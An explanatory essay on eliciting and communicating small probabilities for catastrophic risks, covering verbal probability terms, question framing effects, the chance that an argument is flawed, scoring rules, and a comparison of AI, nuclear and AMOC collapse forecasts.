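Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether the public understands the probability terms used in American intelligence reports. They showed 924 people eight sentences from those reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20%. If a reader took it to mean 1 to 15%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

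The overlap averaged 32% for readers who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the numbers in brackets after them. Offering a link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, raised it only to about 40%, partly because fewer than half the readers used them. "Unlikely" caused the most trouble. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of the same data, suggests that agencies could drop the words and give only the numbers.

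"Unlikely" can also mislead people who understand roughly what probability it stands for. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 people saw a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise. They took both "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean a probability of around 20%. But when asked to choose a rise that fitted the phrase they were given, 60% of the "unlikely" group picked one that no model had projected, compared with 11% of the "small possibility" group. The "unlikely" group were also more inclined to think that the scientist who used the phrase disagreed with colleagues (48% against 22%).

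Calling a catastrophe "unlikely" may suggest that scientists reject the idea, when they mean that it could happen and deserves preparation. Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability", and found that a numerical range of 10 to 33% had much the same effect. They did not test probabilities as low as 0.1%.

### How the question changes the answer

Numerical estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, researchers showed respondents ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, about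 750,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

People may rarely think in percentages below 1%, so someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely writes down a small whole number. The examples may also have lowered the answers. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results don't show how much each change mattered. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed experiments to separate the two effects, such as showing the lightning example as a percentage, or asking for odds after everyday examples like the roll of a die.

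The survey mainly shows that the public has no stable estimate for researchers to measure. People who saw examples gave lower answers, but the examples alone don't make those answers more credible. Their total risk of 1 in 15 million is about 600 times lower than the tournament's estimate for natural hazards alone.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's own participants, because the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far weaker effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI only a thousandfold, it would become 1 in 33,000.

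The institute then began work on better ways to ask forecasters about unlikely events. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* discusses the plan to measure how reliably people handle small probabilities and to find methods that reduce their errors. One candidate is comparative judgement, in which a forecaster says whether extinction is more or less likely than an event with a known probability.

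Estimates of small probabilities also tend to be too high because of what *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls an end-of-scale effect. If the true chance is 0.1%, an estimate can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100. If nine forecasters answer 0.1% and a tenth carelessly answers 10%, their average is about 1.1%, while the median is still 0.1%. That is a good reason to use the median, though it would also stay at 0.1% if the tenth forecaster had noticed a real danger.

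The wording of a question also affects forecasts of AI dates. In their surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues ask some people for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it will arrive within a fixed number of years. The second form produces later dates. Their 2023 survey also asked about two milestones that sound nearly the same. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do the same for every occupation only by 2116. It is hard to believe that machines able to do every task would take another 69 years to be able to do every job.

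Forecasters can catch some of these errors by giving both the year for a set probability and the probability for a set year. Someone who names 2045 as the 50% year but gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2045 has given contradictory answers, and needs to revise at least one before anyone else relies on it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

However carefully a forecaster answers the question, the model behind a very small estimate may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this familiar objection into a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

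P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is not. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The overall risk is about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the calculated risk of 1 in a million, and nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. A refined calculation that gave 1 in 10 million would only reduce the overall risk to about 1 in 99,000, while halving the chance of a mistake would reduce it to about 1 in 167,000. A second argument for the same conclusion would help more. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times, and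 the overall risk would be about 1 in 910,000. But two arguments often share an assumption, and both can fail if it is false.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as a test case because some people feared that this particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. Even if arguments of this kind failed only once in a million, the chance of failure would be 10^34 times the stated risk. So 10^−40 should not be taken as the overall probability of disaster, although the risk might be tiny even if the argument failed.

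The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which usually has no calculation behind it. A forecaster can choose a high value to get a frightening answer or a low one to get a reassuring answer. Stating the value at least lets other people dispute it.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound can also lower an estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, but there is a 50% chance that it is unsound, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then 5.5%. The same correction applies to dates. If a forecaster gives the fold equation a 30% chance of describing the real AMOC, the published 95% interval of 2037 to 2109 supports a 28.5% probability of tipping in that period, plus whatever probability other models add.

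### Scoring small probabilities

A forecaster's record should eventually show whether their small probabilities are too high or too low, but this can take hundreds of results. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions about rare events, and one always gives 0.1% while the other always gives 1%. When an event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001 (lower is better). When an event does happen, they score 0.998 and 0.980, which are both terrible and nearly the same, although the second forecaster thought the event ten times as likely.

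The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It separates forecasts of 0.1% and 1% clearly if the event happens, when they score −6.9 and −4.6. But nearly all such questions end without the event, and the two scores are then almost the same. Each uneventful result is only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as probable under the 0.1% forecast as under the 1% forecast. It would take about 254 such results in a row to favour 0.1% over 1% by 10 to 1, and a single event would then cancel that evidence.

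Researchers cannot collect 254 results on human extinction. They could instead score people on hundreds of unrelated small risks, such as whether a particular volcano will erupt this month. That would identify forecasters who are careful with small probabilities, but those forecasters might still know little about AI or nuclear strategy.

### One number, a range or a set of scenarios

Analysts disagree about whether to give a single number, because small probabilities are so hard to check. The best argument for giving one is that people need it to make decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the 1986 Challenger disaster, argues that people who have to choose cannot avoid rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

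Exact numbers can also be informative. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into broad categories like those that intelligence analysts use, and found that this made the forecasts less accurate. This is good evidence against replacing "70%" with "likely" on questions about elections or ceasefires, but weak evidence about extinction, because it does not show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.4% risk over a century.

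In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) warn that a precise figure can make people overconfident, and that a wrong number can do more harm than none. A range shows how uncertain the estimate is. They cite a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year for the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They argue that a risk that might be as high as 7% a year deserves more attention than one that researchers know to be low, although officials may see a range that wide and conclude that nobody knows enough to act.

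Their argument is persuasive only if the top of the range is credible. If the risk had been 7% a year, the chance of getting through the 60 years to 2025 without such a war would have been only about 1 in 78, so 7% looks too high as a long-run average. Ranges are also easy to misuse. A reader who wants a single number might take the ordinary midpoint, 3.5%, or the geometric mean, 0.08%. The first is about 42 times the second. Forecasters know more than readers about which values are plausible, so they should give a best estimate along with the range.

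Forecasters also have to explain what a range represents. The wide spread of the nuclear experts' answers in the 2045 survey shows how much they disagreed, but each expert may have been more or less certain than the spread suggests.

A third group prefers to avoid probabilities under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. They test policies across many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to provide information for such "robust decisions" and cite work by Robert Lempert and others at RAND.

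Suppose a country is deciding how to prepare for a collapse of the AMOC. The invented figures below give the total cost of each policy in billions of dollars, including any damage it doesn't prevent.

| Policy | No collapse | Late collapse | Early collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Build food reserves | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Rebuild farming entirely | 80 | 80 | 80 |

For each possible future, analysts compare every policy with the best one and call the difference its regret. Doing nothing would be $120 billion worse than the best policy after an early collapse, and rebuilding farming would waste $80 billion if no collapse came. Building reserves is never more than $10 billion worse than the best policy. A government could therefore choose reserves without knowing the probability of any of these futures. That would be useful for tipping points, because their published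 dates range from 2037 to never.

Deciding which futures to include is difficult. If analysts add one in which only rebuilt farms prevent a loss of $10 trillion, rebuilding has by far the smallest maximum regret, however improbable that future is. Analysts who leave it out because it is far-fetched are still using a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a similar problem called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone invents a disaster so enormous that even a tiny probability of it determines the decision. It answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

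Supporters of scenario testing can reply that a rough probability is enough for their purposes. If a collapse will either come early or not happen at all, reserves cost less on average than doing nothing whenever the chance of an early collapse is above about 8%. Forecasters then have to judge only whether the chance is above or below 8%, as with the lower-bound forecasts for 2030. A better estimate is worth paying for only if their range includes 8%.

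### A form for several threats at once

The table below gives the information needed to compare forecasts about different threats. It covers one outcome per threat, with figures from earlier sections. The confidence entries are judgements based on the reasons beside them.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | AI reduces the world's population below 5,000 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people within five years | The AMOC eventually shuts down |
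| Horizon | By 2100 | By 2045 | After 2100; the longest simulations end in 2500 |
| Forecast made | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Central estimate | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% | Superforecasters 1%, experts 5% | 37% of models |
| Range | 0.0005% to 10% among published estimates, some for broader outcomes | 1% to 18.5% for the middle half of experts | 25% to 70% of models, depending on emissions |
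| Confidence and reason | Very low: no precedent or agreed model | Low: decades without nuclear war, but wide disagreement | Low: clear physical mechanism, but few long simulations |
| Policy assumptions | Forecasters' own expectations of how people will respond | Forecasters' own expectations; six reforms together would halve the risk | Emissions follow an intermediate path |
| Dependence on other threats | Rivalry or war could push states to use untested systems | AI could weaken deterrence; climate stress could worsen conflicts | War or AI could change emissions |
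| What would change the estimate | AGI by 2070 would raise it to 1% (superforecasters) or 6% (experts) | A deliberate nuclear attack before 2030 would multiply the experts' figure by four | A different emissions path, or long simulations that include Greenland's meltwater |

The central estimates cannot be used to rank the threats. The climate figure is by far the highest, but it is a share of models rather than a probability, and it refers to a change in the ocean that people could survive. The nuclear figures are for a war that might kill about one person in 800, while the AI figures are for the death of nearly everyone. A ranking would require estimates of the same outcome over the same time horizon for each threat.

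The row on dependence is for readers who want to combine the estimates. The last row follows a rule in ICD 203, in which ODNI asks analysts to name the signs that would change a judgement and to explain how each new judgement differs from the last. The forecasts in the AI column most need such an update because they predate ChatGPT. A forecaster who raised the 0.38% should explain whether AGI now seems closer or the resulting systems seem harder to control. Evidence that companies can control their systems would count against only the second reason.
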